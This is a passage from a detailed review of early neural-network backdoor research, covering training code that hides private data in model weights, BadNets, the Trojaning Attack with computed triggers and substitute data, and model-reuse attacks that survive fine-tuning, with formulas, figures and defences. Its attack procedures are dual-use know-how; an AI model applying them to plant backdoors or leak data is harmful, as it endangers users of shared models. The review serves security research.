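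If the user publishes the model, the supplier can read its weights, which is called white-box access. Each weight is a 32-bit number, and most models work just as well if the last 20 or so bits are wrong. In the simplest attack, the supplier's code trains the model normally, compresses and encrypts some of the private data, and writes the result over those last bits. A model with *ℓ* weights and *b* spare bits in each can hold *ℓ* × *b* bits.

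Song and colleagues tried this on a program that sorts newsgroup posts by topic. It had 2.6 million weights with 22 spare bits in each, enough for 57 million bits, or 70% of the training documents in compressed form. The supplier could recover them without error. The program sorted 80.60% of test documents correctly, compared with 80.58% for a version with no hidden data.

A user who suspects this can overwrite the last bits with random noise, which destroys the hidden data without affecting accuracy. That would not remove data hidden by another of their methods, which stores it in the signs of the weights by adding a term to the training error, much as the watermark does. With this method they hid 25 photographs in a network that classifies faces as male or female, without reducing its accuracy, and recovered them almost perfectly.

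Often the user keeps the weights private but lets customers send inputs and see the model's answers, which is called black-box access. For this case, the supplier's code adds artificial images to the training set and gives them labels that encode the private data. The supplier knows how the code generates these images, so he can regenerate them later, submit them as a customer and read the data from the answers.

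The face classifier has only two possible answers, so each artificial image carries one bit. Song and colleagues rounded the brightness of each pixel to one of 16 levels, which takes four bits and therefore four artificial images. A photograph of 50 by 50 pixels needs 10,000 of them. Adding 170,000 artificial images to about 57,000 real ones let the supplier recover 17 recognisable faces and lowered the classifier's accuracy from 97.44% to 96.94%. A network that had to identify 530 people lost more accuracy, at least 2.6 percentage points.

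The user might notice that training takes about four times as long, or that a customer has sent 170,000 strange images. Inspecting the weights would probably not help, because Song and colleagues found that they looked no different from the weights of a normally trained network. They advised users to demand a supplier's code and understand what it does, but warned that reading it may not reveal the attack, because adding artificial images and adding terms to the training error are both standard practice.

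### What each supplier controls

The artificial images work like triggers, since the supplier chooses them in advance and the network gives a prearranged answer to each. Unlike the attackers in the other two papers, the supplier wants to obtain the user's data rather than cause a wrong decision. Song and colleagues left to future work how a malicious supplier might build models that are easy to fool. Later researchers used training code to plant ordinary backdoors.

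| | BadNets: trainer | *Neural Trojans*: vendor | Song and colleagues: code supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| User receives | Weights for her architecture | A finished network | A training program |
| Who runs the training | The trainer | The vendor | The user, or a platform she trusts |
| Supplier sees the training data | Yes | Yes | No, only his code does |
| Supplier's control of the weights | Complete | Complete, in a network he designed | Only through code he can't supervise |
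| User's check | Accuracy on data the trainer has not seen | Accuracy on data they both have | Accuracy on her test data, and how far it falls below training accuracy |
| Supplier needs later | Someone to present the trigger | An input of the trigger's kind | The published model, or answers from it |

The code supplier has the weakest position because his code has to work the first time, on data he has never seen, whereas a hired trainer can test his backdoor before delivery and try again if it fails. But the supplier can attack users whom the other two attackers cannot reach. Someone who did all her training in-house because BadNets worried her would still be exposed if she used his code.

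### How much came from hardware security

*Neural Trojans* explicitly draws on hardware security. The paper by Song and colleagues shows no sign of that influence, and they place their work among privacy attacks on machine learning. Whether BadNets draws on hardware security is less clear.

Garg, one of BadNets' three original authors, had worked for years on chips from untrusted factories. NYU's *Hardware Security*, his group's account of this research, includes a 2013 proposal to divide a chip among several factories so that none sees the whole design. *Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2016), which Garg co-wrote, has the untrusted chip prove that each of its results is correct, and a trusted processor or chip checks the proof. In I-Connect007's *Cybersecurity Researchers Design a Chip that Checks for Sabotage*, Garg said of a hardware trojan that "it might not show up during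 post-fabrication testing" and that the chip could begin to misbehave two years later. Similarly, the user in BadNets may not find a backdoor by testing the model on her validation set.

In June 2017, two months before BadNets, Garg and Gu applied such proofs to neural networks. Ghodsi, Gu and Garg (2017), in *SafetyNets*, considered a user who pays a cloud provider to run a network that she already has. The provider might save money by running a simpler one, or might alter the answers. In their method, it has to prove a claim of the form

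*y* = Σ *g*(*x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>*n*</sub>)

where *g* is a polynomial and the sum covers every way of setting the *n* variables to 0 or 1. The provider first sends *h*(*x*<sub>1</sub>), the same sum with *x*<sub>1</sub> left open. The user checks that *h*(0) + *h*(1) = *y*, picks a random number *q*, and asks for a proof that *h*(*q*) is right, which is a claim with one variable fewer. After *n* rounds, only a single value of *g* is left, and she computes it herself. A provider who lied at the start would almost certainly fail one of these checks. In practice, the chance of missing a wrong computation was below one in a billion, and checking took the user between 8 and 82 times less time than running the network herself.

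The method verifies that the provider ran the agreed weights correctly, but it would not expose a BadNet. If those weights contained a backdoor, the user would still receive a valid proof when the network classified a stickered stop sign as a speed limit sign. Ghodsi and colleagues noted that the method cannot catch errors that come from the model itself, and they did not attempt to verify training.

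NYU describes its work on neural networks as a later use of the proofs it had developed against hardware trojans. This connects SafetyNets to chip security, though the paper never mentions hardware trojans. The link is weaker for BadNets, which cites no research on hardware trojans. Its only borrowing from manufacturing is the phrase "model supply chain", which it coined by analogy with supply chains for physical products. Garg clearly knew about the problem of the untrusted factory when he worked on BadNets, but nothing in the paper shows that the idea came from that problem.

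## Corrupting a published model without its training data (2017–2018)

In *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, Liu and colleagues at Purdue and Nanjing universities described an attacker who arrives after an honest developer has trained and published a model. He downloads the model, adds a backdoor and uploads the result for others to use. The hired trainer, the vendor and the code supplier, by contrast, all do their damage before the user has a model. The group, which was unconnected with the Maryland one, issued the work as a Purdue report in 2017 and presented a longer version at NDSS, a security conference, in February 2018. Neither version cites BadNets or *Neural Trojans*.

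### Why start from someone else's model

In the group's example, a company publishes a network that steers a car. An attacker downloads it, retrains it to make a U-turn whenever a special sign stands by the road, and republishes it. The republished network differs from the original only in its weights, and the car drives as before when the sign is absent.

This attacker knows the architecture and the weights but has no training or test data. Liu and colleagues thought this matched how people shared models on sites such as Caffe Model Zoo and Gradientzoo. Reuse was common. Liu and colleagues mention in their conference slides that Mozilla's speech recogniser DeepSpeech had more than 16,000 downloads in two months. In *TrojanZoo*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) cite an estimate that more than 13.7% of deep learning projects on GitHub reused a pretrained model as of 2016.

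The attacker doesn't need anyone to hire him, so far more people could attempt this than could pose as a cloud provider. But he has to get users to choose his copy over the original, which is still online. A user who knows where the model came from can compare the two files, whereas the buyer in *Neural Trojans* had no clean network to compare hers with. The comparison would only show that the weights had changed, though, and people also republish altered models for honest reasons, such as having improved them. In *A Data-free Backdoor Injection Approach in Neural Networks*, Lv, Yue and colleagues (2023) make the attacker's task easier by assuming he is an insider at a model-sharing site who replaces the original file with the altered one.

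For the networks in their experiments, the lack of training data was partly a restriction that Liu and colleagues chose. Their code repository links to data from the original training sets of the face, speech and age networks, and a real attacker could have trained on it. In their final attack, they used the original data only to measure results, except in one later test. Two designs they abandoned assumed the attacker had some of it.

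### Computing the trigger

In BadNets, the attacker picks a sticker and trains the network to respond to it. Liu and colleagues instead looked for a pattern that the network already responds to strongly. In their method, the attacker chooses only the trigger's shape and position, such as the outline of the Apple logo on a photograph of a face, and an algorithm finds the colours.

The attacker first selects a neuron, or occasionally several, in one of the inner layers. Some neurons hardly react to changes in the pixels, so he takes the one with the strongest connections to the layer before it, measured by the sum of the absolute values of its incoming weights. In one test on a face recognition network, this rule picked neuron 81, and the computed trigger raised its output from 0 to 107, while the output of a randomly chosen neuron stayed at 0. On images of the original kind with the trigger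 added, the attack succeeded 91.6% of the time using neuron 81 and 47.4% using the random one.

The trigger is the pattern that makes this cost as small as possible:

cost(*x*) = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> (*t*<sub>*k*</sub> − *f*<sub>*k*</sub>(*x*))<sup>2</sup>

Here *x* is the image, *f*<sub>*k*</sub>(*x*) is the *k*th selected neuron's output for that image, and *t*<sub>*k*</sub> is the very high output the attacker wants from that neuron. Squaring makes the cost positive whether the output is too low or too high, and the cost is zero when every selected neuron produces its target output.

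The algorithm starts with random colours inside the chosen shape and zeros everywhere else, then repeats one adjustment:

*x* ← *x* − *η* (∂cost/∂*x* ∘ *M*)

The gradient ∂cost/∂*x* contains one number per pixel value, which shows how the cost changes when that value increases slightly. The step size is *η*. The mask *M* is 1 inside the shape and 0 outside, and ∘ multiplies the two grids entry by entry, so only the pixels inside the shape change. Unlike ordinary training, this procedure adjusts the image and keeps the weights fixed. It stops when the cost falls below a threshold or after a set number of steps. The neuron doesn't have to reach its target. In the paper's example, the target is 100, and raising the neuron's value from 0.1 to 10 is enough.

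*Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, a 2020 survey, calls this a model-specific attack because the attacker tailors the trigger to one network. In BadNets, by contrast, the trainer could use the same yellow square on any network.

### Substitute faces

The attacker now has to connect the neuron to the output he wants. Retraining the network only on images with the trigger could damage its ability to recognise everyone else. He has no photographs of those people to train on, so he computes substitute images.

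For each person the network can recognize, the attacker starts with an average of many faces from an unrelated public collection. He then adjusts the whole image to reduce (1 − *F*<sub>*n*</sub>(*x*))<sup>2</sup>, where *F*<sub>*n*</sub>(*x*) is the network's confidence that image *x* shows person *n*. The result usually looks nothing like that person, but the network identifies it as that person with high confidence, so it can serve as a training example.

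Images made this way have sharp jumps between neighbouring pixels, which the network might learn as if they were features of a face. After each adjustment, the algorithm therefore replaces the image *x* with a smoother image *y* that minimises *E*(*x*, *y*) + *λV*(*y*). The first term is half the sum of the squared differences between *y* and *x*, and keeps *y* close to the original. The second measures the differences between neighbouring pixels in *y*, and *λ* sets how much smoothness counts. In one comparison, smoothing raised the altered network's clean accuracy from 69.7% to 71.4%. (The paper's text puts the gain at 2.7 points, but its own figures differ by 1.7.)

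The attacker then adds each substitute to the training set twice, once unchanged with the label of the person it represents and once with the trigger and the target's label. The attacker retrains only the layers after the selected neuron, which strengthens the path from that neuron to the target label. Retraining also weakens other connections to that label, so that the model does not start classifying ordinary photographs of other people as the target.

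The best layer to take the neuron from was usually in the middle of the network. A neuron near the input depends on only a small part of the image, and therefore on only part of the trigger, while choosing one near the output leaves few weights to retrain.

### Simpler designs that failed

The group settled on this procedure after several others had failed. The first was incremental learning, a family of methods for training a finished network on something new while preserving what it has already learned. They trained the face network further on a public collection of photographs of people outside its training set, with the trigger added. The backdoor then worked on 99% of that collection but on only 36% of the original images with the trigger. Incremental learning preserves earlier training by making small changes to the weights, which were not enough to override the network's strong response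 to a face it had been trained on.

In another attempt, the researchers assumed that the attacker had some of the training data. They retrained the network on larger and larger portions of it, watched how the weights changed, and extrapolated to the full set. The best of three extrapolation formulas gave 64% clean accuracy and 68% attack success. They also tried a trigger chosen by the attacker, such as a company logo, by finding the neurons that reacted to it and increasing their weights by hand. This gave 65% clean accuracy and 64% attack success. An arbitrary logo tends to affect many neurons slightly but none strongly.

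Finally, Liu and colleagues computed a trigger that directly excited the output for the target person instead of an inner neuron. Clean accuracy was 78.0% with either trigger, but attack success on original images dropped from 100% to 18.7%. They argued that a small patch of pixels often has too weak an influence on the final output, and that starting at the last layer leaves no later layers to retrain.

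Their explanation for the logo's failure applies more to their method than to attacks without training data in general. Lv and colleagues later planted backdoors with ordinary patches, using images unrelated to the network's task. They fine-tuned the network on these images, some with the trigger, and penalised any change from the original network's outputs on the images without the trigger. Those original outputs served as the reference for normal behaviour, so the attacker didn't need to reconstruct any data. On classification tasks, the attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time and reduced performance by about 2%.

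An attacker who alters and republishes a model may still be at a disadvantage to one hired to train it. Pang and colleagues tested eight attacks under the same conditions and found that training a corrupted network from scratch often worked better than altering a clean one.

### Five networks

Liu and colleagues tested the attack on five published networks. The face network, VGG-Face, recognises 2,622 people. The speech network recognises spoken digits, and its trigger is a short hissing noise. The age network assigns faces to one of eight age ranges. The sentence network classifies text as positive or negative, and its trigger is the five-word sequence "trope everyday mythology sparkles ruthless". The fifth network steers a simulated car.

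| Network | Clean accuracy after the attack | Loss of clean accuracy | Success on original data | Success on outside data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 75.4% | 2.6 points | 95.5% | 100% |
| Speech | 96% | 3 points | 100% | 100% |
| Age | 55.6% | 0.2 points | 100% | 100% |
| Sentence | 75.5% | 3.5 points | 90.8% | 88.6% |

"Original data" comes from the dataset that accompanied the network, and "outside data" is similar material that the group collected elsewhere. For the face network, the outside photographs show people it was not trained to recognise. These photographs are much easier to attack because the network does not strongly favour another answer. Even with the badly chosen neuron, the attack worked on 99.7% of them. An intruder who wants to pass as an employee is normally someone the network was not trained to recognise, so the outside-data figure is the relevant one for that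 attack.

The sentence result is less impressive than it looks, because the network has only two possible outputs and the attacker wanted "positive". If about half the test sentences were already positive, an unaltered network would score around 50% on this measure. The attack scored 75.3% with the single word "affirming" as the trigger.

The visibility of the face trigger is also uncertain. The main results describe it as covering 7% of the image and being 70% transparent. In separate tests of a square trigger, success on original images was 98.8% when the trigger was solid, 86.8% at 30% transparency and only 36.2% at 70%. The 95.5% in the table comes from a comparison of trigger shapes, in which the square also scored 86.8%, the same as at 30% transparency. The trigger in the main result was therefore probably 30% transparent (70% opaque), which would make it easier to see than the description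 suggests.

Shrinking the trigger also reduced the attack's success rate and the face network's accuracy on clean images. When the trigger covered 10% of the image, the attack always worked and clean accuracy did not fall. At 4%, the attack succeeded on 71.5% of original images and clean accuracy fell by 22.8 points. A guard is less likely to notice a smaller trigger, but the loss of accuracy can make a user more likely to reject the network.

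The attacker retrained the steering network to turn slightly right when a trigger, a roadside billboard, came into view. The network outputs an angle, so the attack has no success rate in the usual sense. The steering error stayed at 0.018 on the normal track but rose to 0.393 with the billboard in view, and the car eventually left the track. One slightly wrong angle would matter little, but the network outputs a new angle for every frame, and the errors add up. The result also extends the attack beyond classifiers, the only targets in BadNets.

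### Copies that score higher than the original

In the conference version, the attacker can give users a reason to download the altered copy by retraining it partly on the public dataset they are likely to test it on. Liu and colleagues did this with the four networks in the table and with two well-known image classifiers from Gradientzoo, VGG16 and GoogLeNet.

| Network | Accuracy of the altered copy | Gain over the original | Success on original data | Success on outside data |
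|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 79.6% | 1.6 points | 67.2% | 98.3% |
| Speech | 99.0% | 0 points | 96.8% | 100% |
| Age | 63.7% | 7.9 points | 84.9% | 86.4% |
| Sentence | 79.3% | 0.3 points | 80.1% | 74.0% |
| VGG16 | 71.0% | 2.7 points | 99% | 100% |
| GoogLeNet | 69.3% | 0.3 points | 66.4% | 99.8% |

Five of the six copies scored higher than the original, and the speech network equalled it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the copies have overfitted to the data used to score them, so the gains don't mean that they classify new images better. The first four networks were also retrained on the original data, which the attacker was otherwise assumed not to have. The backdoor usually became less reliable too. On original faces, its success rate fell from 95.5% to 67.2%.

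The BadNets user has a private validation set, so the trainer must keep his network's score on it from falling too far. A downloader who compares models on a public benchmark is using data that the attacker also has, and if she picks the highest score, she will choose the corrupted VGG16 over the clean one. The attacker can also cite the higher score as an innocent reason for changing the weights. Testing both models on her own new photographs would probably show her that the improvement was not real, but it would not reveal the backdoor.

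The group did not upload any of these copies, for security and ethical reasons, so the experiment shows that an attacker can make an attractive copy but not how many people would download it. *Backdoor in Seconds* (2024) later used the same idea as part of its attack. The attacker takes a large model from a site such as Hugging Face, improves it on some tasks while adding the backdoor, and advertises it as better than the original. Hong and colleagues also include someone who republishes a model among the attackers they consider.

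### A day, or several

Liu and colleagues present speed as one of the attack's main advantages. The abstract of the paper promises an attack in "minutes to hours", and the text concludes that it can corrupt a very complex model "within a single day". The times they measured, in minutes, do not support this for the face network:

| Network | Computing the trigger | Making substitute data | Retraining | Total |
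|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 12.7 | 5,000 | 218 | 3.6 days |
| Speech | 2.9 | 400 | 21 | 7.1 hours |
| Age | 2.5 | 350 | 61 | 6.9 hours |
| Sentence | 0.5 | 100 | 4 | 1.7 hours |
| Driving | 1 | 100 | 2 | 1.7 hours |

Making the substitute faces alone took 5,000 minutes, or about three and a half days. The 2017 report by Liu and colleagues contains the same times and the same claim, so the revision for the conference did not correct the mistake. The slides for the talk correctly give "several days" for the face network.

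The correction barely weakens the argument. The group ran everything on a laptop with no GPU, and an attacker could divide the work among several computers, since he can make each substitute face independently. A few days on a laptop is still very little computation compared with training a face recogniser from scratch.

The number of labels matters more. Reconstruction takes just under two minutes per person, or three and a half days for 2,622 people. On the same laptop, 30,000 labels would take about 40 days even if the network were no larger. *DBIA* (2021), a later attack that also needs no original data, gives this as a reason for abandoning reconstruction, citing an image model with two billion weights and a training set with 30,000 labels. Lv and colleagues raise the same objection and add that reconstruction works only for classifiers, and not, for instance, for networks that generate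 images. This is slightly too strong, because Liu and colleagues had applied their attack to a steering network. Cao, Jia and colleagues went further in *DFBA*, planting a backdoor in a finished classifier without data or retraining.

### Looking for a dominant label

Liu and colleagues proposed a defence that relies on a side effect of the retraining. Strengthening the path to the target label should make the network somewhat more likely to output that label in general, even when it is wrong. So the user collects the network's wrong answers and counts how often each label occurs. The original face network's errors were spread almost evenly over all the labels, while label 14, the target, clearly stood out among the altered network's errors.

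At 75.4% accuracy, the altered face network would make 246 errors on a user's 1,000 labelled test photographs. There are 2,622 possible labels, so most should not appear among the errors at all. If 20 of the errors named the same person, the user would have good reason to be suspicious. With the sentence network, a similar number of errors would fall on only two labels, and even an unaltered network might easily produce one of them more often. The check would also work poorly against the all-to-all attack in BadNets, which has no single target.

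Liu and colleagues reported similar patterns in their other altered networks, but they gave no threshold for suspicion and no false-alarm rate. They also did not say whether they counted errors only on ordinary images. If some of the images contained the trigger, that would explain why the target label dominated, and a user who didn't know the trigger could not repeat the test. They presented the idea as a possible defence and left further work for later.

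They also tested feature squeezing, which was designed to defend against adversarial examples and simplifies each image before it reaches the network. Reducing the number of colours made the backdoor work more often on original faces and badly damaged clean accuracy. Blurring was more effective, even though the attacker had prepared for it by retraining the network on blurred images. The strongest blur cut attack success on original faces from 86.2% to 52.1%, while clean accuracy fell from 68.95% to 59.9%. The group described the two declines as similar, but the drop in attack success was almost four times as large. Their claim that the defence failed is better supported for strangers' faces, on which the attack still worked 98% of the time.

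Counting a model's errors requires labelled images, and many people download a model because they have few of their own. In his doctoral dissertation, *Trojan Attacks and Defenses on Deep Neural Networks*, Liu later scanned downloaded models by stimulating individual neurons and reconstructing possible triggers. Other researchers developed detectors that need no clean data. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (2026) tested such detectors on more than 30,000 models and found that they fail on most pretrained ones.

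## Backdoors that survive the user's own fine-tuning (2017–2018)

In most of the experiments described so far, the victim used the corrupted network unchanged. But many people who downloaded a model fine-tuned it on clean data for their own task, which could easily wipe out a backdoor. Gu and colleagues and Liu and colleagues each tested this once. In both tests, the trigger still did damage but no longer produced an answer the attacker had chosen. A third group, led from Lehigh University, designed its attack for retrained models and kept control of the answer, but only for particular images picked in advance.

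### From American signs to Swedish ones

In the second BadNets scenario, the user retrains part of a downloaded network. The attacker still wants the network to pass the user's accuracy check and give wrong answers on inputs with the trigger, but the formal goal no longer specifies which wrong answer.

Gu and colleagues took a US traffic-sign network with a backdoor and adapted it to recognise Swedish signs, as a user might. They kept the convolutional layers as the feature extractor. In the three fully connected layers above, every neuron receives every output of the layer below. The group enlarged the last layer to five outputs, because the Swedish data had five kinds of sign and the US data only three, and retrained all three layers from scratch on clean Swedish images. They did the same with a US network without a backdoor for comparison.

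The honest Swedish network classified 72.7% of ordinary signs correctly and 70.2% of signs with the trigger. The corrupted network classified 74.9% of ordinary signs correctly, so a user would have had no reason to reject it. On signs with the trigger, its accuracy was only 61.6%, 8.6 points below the honest network's.

The trigger's effect varied a lot by type of sign. On mandatory signs, it lowered the corrupted network's accuracy by 22.3 points and the clean network's by only 4.8. On warning signs, the corrupted network lost a similar 22.6 points, but the clean one lost 17.3, so most of the corrupted network's drop probably had nothing to do with the backdoor.

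The backdoor survived because the user did not retrain the part of the network that contained it. The neurons that had responded only to stickers in the US network also responded to stickers on Swedish signs. The user had replaced the layers that turned this signal into a wrong label, but the signal still changed the answers, probably because the new layers never learned to handle it. The Swedish training images had no stickers, so these neurons were nearly inactive throughout the retraining, and the weights leading out of them would have stayed close to their random starting values. A sticker would then add more or less random amounts to the scores, which would make some answers wrong without favouring any label the attacker wants.

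### Where the 25% comes from

The abstract of BadNets reports an average drop in accuracy of 25% when the trigger is present, much more than any average above. The figure comes from a strengthened version of the attack. Gu and colleagues edited the US network by hand, multiplying the weights leading into the trigger neurons by a factor *k*. Apart from the bias, this makes each neuron's signal *k* times as strong. They then retrained each edited version into a separate Swedish network.

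| Factor *k* | Ordinary signs correct | Signs with trigger correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unedited) | 74.9% | 61.6% | 13.3 points |
| 10 | 71.3% | 49.7% | 21.6 points |
| 20 | 68.3% | 45.1% | 23.2 points |
| 30 | 65.3% | 40.5% | 24.8 points |
| 50 | 62.4% | 34.3% | 28.1 points |
| 100 | 59.4% | 30.8% | 28.6 points |

At *k* = 20, accuracy on signs with the trigger was 45.1%, 25.1 points below the honest network's 70.2%. The edit also reduced accuracy on ordinary signs to 68.3%, 4.4 points below the honest network. The paper's text gives this loss as 3%, which does not match its tables. The trigger neurons evidently respond a little to ordinary Swedish signs too, since amplifying them reduced accuracy on those signs.

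A factor of 10 looks like a better choice for the attacker. It puts accuracy 20.5 points below the honest network's on triggered signs and only 1.4 points below on ordinary ones. Beyond 50, further amplification lowers accuracy on ordinary signs almost as much as on triggered ones. But a real attacker would not have this table, because every row depends on the user's own data and retraining. He would have to guess *k*, and if the user insisted on 70% accuracy, she would reject a network amplified by 20. She might also test the download on US signs before adapting it, and Gu and colleagues do not report the edited networks' accuracy on those.

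### From age to gender

Liu and colleagues tested retraining on their altered age-recognition network, using a trigger that covered 7% of the image and was 30% transparent. In their scenario, a user wants the network to recognise gender instead, so she retrains its last two layers. One of these has no weights and only converts scores into probabilities, so she effectively retrains a single layer.

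The resulting gender classifier got 76.2% of ordinary faces right, compared with 76.7% for one made from the clean age network. With the trigger added, the figures were 56.0% and 74.8% respectively. This 18.8-point difference is more than twice what the unedited BadNets backdoor achieved, though the two tests are too different for a fair comparison. In this test, the user replaced much less of the network, and the attacker had computed the trigger to excite a chosen neuron strongly.

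If the test set had equal numbers of men and women, guessing would be right about half the time, and the trigger removed about three quarters of the classifier's advantage over guessing. A score of 56% could mean that the answers had become nearly random, or that the classifier gave almost every face with the trigger the same gender. The second would be more useful to an attacker, who could test the finished classifier to find out which gender it was. Liu and colleagues report only the accuracy, and they counted its fall as a success because the age range that the attacker had originally chosen was no longer a possible output.

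In both tests, the user left the feature layers unchanged, so neither test shows that a backdoor can survive changes to the weights that hold it. The attackers also did not control which answer the model gave. Uncontrolled errors might be enough for someone who wants to cause accidents, but an intruder who wants to pass as a particular employee needs the system to give that employee's name.

### An attack on one photograph

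Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Reuse Attacks on Deep Learning Systems*, gave the attacker that control. They treat a system as a feature extractor *f* and a classifier *g*, whose combined output for an input *x* is *g*(*f*(*x*)). The attacker supplies only a slightly altered extractor, without knowing what classifier the user will add, what data she will fine-tune on, or whether she will retrain the whole system or only the classifier.

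The attacker does have two inputs from the user's task. He wants the system to get the target, *x*₋, wrong, and the reference, *x*₊, is an example of the answer he wants instead. To get past a face recognition system, he could use a photograph of himself as the target and one of an employee, perhaps from social media, as the reference. The reference solves the problem that defeated the earlier attacks, because it shows him what an input with the desired label looks like even though he has never seen the user's list of labels.

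The whole target image acts as the trigger, with no sticker or other added pattern, and other images should be unaffected. Ji and colleagues argue that this makes their setting more realistic than those of BadNets and the Trojaning Attack, because the attacker doesn't need to tamper with the system's inputs. But it also limits him severely, because he has to choose which images to attack before he publishes the model and needs copies of them, whereas a BadNets sticker works on any stop sign. In a hospital, for example, he would need a picture of the patient's skin that closely matches the one the doctor will later submit.

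### Choosing which weights to change

The attack changes a small share of the extractor's weights so that the target's features resemble the reference's. A feature extractor may output thousands of numbers, so the attacker first has to work out which ones matter.

He makes noisy copies of each of his two images. For each pixel *i*, a mask value *m*<sub>*i*</sub> between 0 and 1 sets how much of the original to keep:

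new *x*<sub>*i*</sub> = *m*<sub>*i*</sub>*x*<sub>*i*</sub> + (1 − *m*<sub>*i*</sub>)*η*

Here *η* is random noise. Optimisation finds a mask that keeps as little of the image as possible while still letting the original, published model recognise it. The noise then falls mostly on unimportant parts such as the background.

The copies should all look alike to a classifier, so features that stay the same across them are probably the ones it relies on. Each feature *i* gets a score

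*s*<sub>*i*</sub> = *μ*<sub>*i*</sub> / *σ*<sub>*i*</sub>

where *μ*<sub>*i*</sub> is its average over the copies and *σ*<sub>*i*</sub> its standard deviation. A feature that averages 5 with a standard deviation of 0.5 scores 10, while one with the same average and a standard deviation of 5 scores only 1. The features with the largest scores, ignoring the sign, are called the salient features. Let *I*₋ be the salient features of the target and *I*₊ those of the reference. In a speech recogniser, Ji and colleagues found that the 64 most salient features of different recordings hardly overlapped. This helps the attacker, because he can change the features that matter for one input without disturbing those that matter for others.

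Next, he calculates two numbers for each weight *w*. The positive impact measures how far a small increase in *w* would move the target towards the reference:

pos(*w*) = Σ<sub>*i* in *I*₊</sub> (∂*f*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*₋)/∂*w*) *s*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*₊) − Σ<sub>*i* in *I*₋</sub> (∂*f*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*₋)/∂*w*) *s*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*₋)

The derivative ∂*f*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*₋)/∂*w* is the rate at which feature *i* of the target changes with *w*. The first sum counts movement towards the reference's salient features, and the second subtracts movement that strengthens the target's own.

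The negative impact measures how much changing *w* would disturb the reference image:

neg(*w*) = Σ<sub>*i* in *I*₊</sub> |(∂*f*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*₊)/∂*w*) *s*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*₊)|

The bars make every term positive because a disturbance in either direction is bad here. Ideally, the attacker would measure the disturbance to all the other images the system might see, but he has none from the user's task, so he uses the reference instead.

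Within one layer, the attacker picks the weights whose positive impact, ignoring its sign, is above the *θ*th percentile and whose negative impact is below the (100 − *θ*)th. He changes each of them by *λ* pos(*w*), where *λ* is a small step size. He recalculates the salient features and repeats the process until the target's features stop changing or no weight qualifies. With *θ* = 95, a weight must be in the top 5% for positive impact and the bottom 5% for negative impact. If the two measures were unrelated, about 0.25% of the layer's weights would qualify in each round, compared with 0.01% at *θ* = 99.

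### A skin-cancer screener

The main experiment copied a published system that classifies photographs of skin lesions about as accurately as dermatologists. Ji and colleagues took the feature extractor of Inception, a network trained on ImageNet, added a small classifier and fine-tuned the whole system on 80% of 3,239 lesion images. These fell into three groups: malignant, melanocytic and epidermal. The version without a backdoor classified 77.2% of the remaining images correctly.

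For each attack, the group randomly picked a target image that the honest system classified correctly and a reference image from another class. With *θ* = 95, the finished system gave the attacker's answer for 98 of 100 target images. Its accuracy on ordinary lesions was 0.3 points below the honest system's, a difference of about two images in a test set of about 648, which no user could distinguish from chance. On ImageNet, the extractor's original task, accuracy fell by 0.1 points.

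A looser or stricter choice of weights worked less well. At *θ* = 65, the attack succeeded 80% of the time and accuracy on lesions fell by 1.2 points. At *θ* = 99, accuracy fell by only 0.2 points, but the success rate dropped to 76% because too few weights qualified.

The group also fine-tuned the system for up to 500 passes through the data to see whether the effect would fade. From about 400 passes on, the attack's success rate held steady at around 96%. Unlike in the Swedish and gender tests, the user also changed the feature layers, so the attack survived changes to the weights that held it.

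The attacker doesn't know what classifier the user will choose, so the group tried several:

| Classifier on top of the altered extractor | Attack success | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One fully connected layer | 98% | 0.3 points |
| Two fully connected layers | 99% | 0.4 points |
| Residual block and one fully connected layer | 94% | 0.9 points |
| Convolutional layer and one fully connected layer | 80% | 1.1 points |

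(A residual block is a set of layers that adds a correction to its own input.) Seventy-three percent of the altered extractors worked with all the alternative classifiers. Ji and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of most classifiers. If *g* is close to a weighted sum, moving an image's features towards another class moves the final scores the same way, whatever the weights are. The results in the table fit this explanation, since the convolutional classifier resisted the attack best and is further from a weighted sum than a single fully connected layer.

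The attacker can also target several images at once. With ten targets, the attack succeeded on all ten 90% of the time, which works out to roughly 99% per image. Accuracy on lesions fell by 1.2 points.

Adding random noise to the extractor's weights was a poor defence. Noise of up to 2.5% of the average weight cut attack success to 88% but lowered accuracy by 7.5 points. Ji and colleagues also considered digital signatures, which would let a user check that a model came from its stated source. They thought this would be difficult in practice because storing the same model with 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers also changes the weights, and a difference of about 0.0001 in a weight is enough for the attack.

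These results show that the attack survives extensive retraining, but they do not show that it would work on a new photograph. The group also tested ten noisy copies of each target image, and whenever the original succeeded, all ten copies did too. But each set of copies came from a single picture and was made with the same kind of noise that the attacker had used to prepare the attack. A second photograph of the same mole would differ in angle, lighting and distance, and might have quite different features.

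### Speech, faces and steering

The attack worked about as well on two other classifiers. The group adapted a recogniser of spoken digits to a new set of recordings, and it gave the attacker's answer for 96% of the targets while losing 0.6 points on the new task. They then adapted a face network trained on 2,622 people to 500 others. The attack succeeded for 97% of the target photographs, and the network lost 0.3 points.

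In the speech experiment, the backdoor's survival also depended on which layer the attacker altered. Near the input, he had to make large changes, which hurt accuracy and still often failed. Near the output, small changes were enough, but the user's fine-tuning tended to undo them. A middle layer worked best, as Liu and colleagues had also found, though for reasons unrelated to fine-tuning.

When the user trained only a new classifier on top of the altered speech extractor, the attack succeeded every time, but her system was about 12 points less accurate than a fully tuned one. The lower accuracy gave her a good reason to retrain everything, even if she wasn't worried about an attack.

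The last system steered a car with three cameras, each with its own feature extractor. The attacker supplied an altered extractor for one, two or all three cameras and targeted the centre camera's image of a particular scene. The unaltered system's average squared error in the steering angle was 0.018. On the targeted scenes, the error rose to between 0.18 and 0.26, depending on the combination of extractors. The error reached 0.67 when the attacker had all three images of a scene and had supplied all three extractors.

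Ji and colleagues describe the altered systems as behaving much like unaltered ones on other scenes, but their figures support this less well here than in the other experiments. When only the centre image was the target, the average squared error on ordinary scenes changed by between 0.0018 and 0.0035, which is 10% to 19% of the unaltered system's error. A user who compared the two systems might notice the difference, but would normally have only one of them.

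### Is the size of the model to blame?

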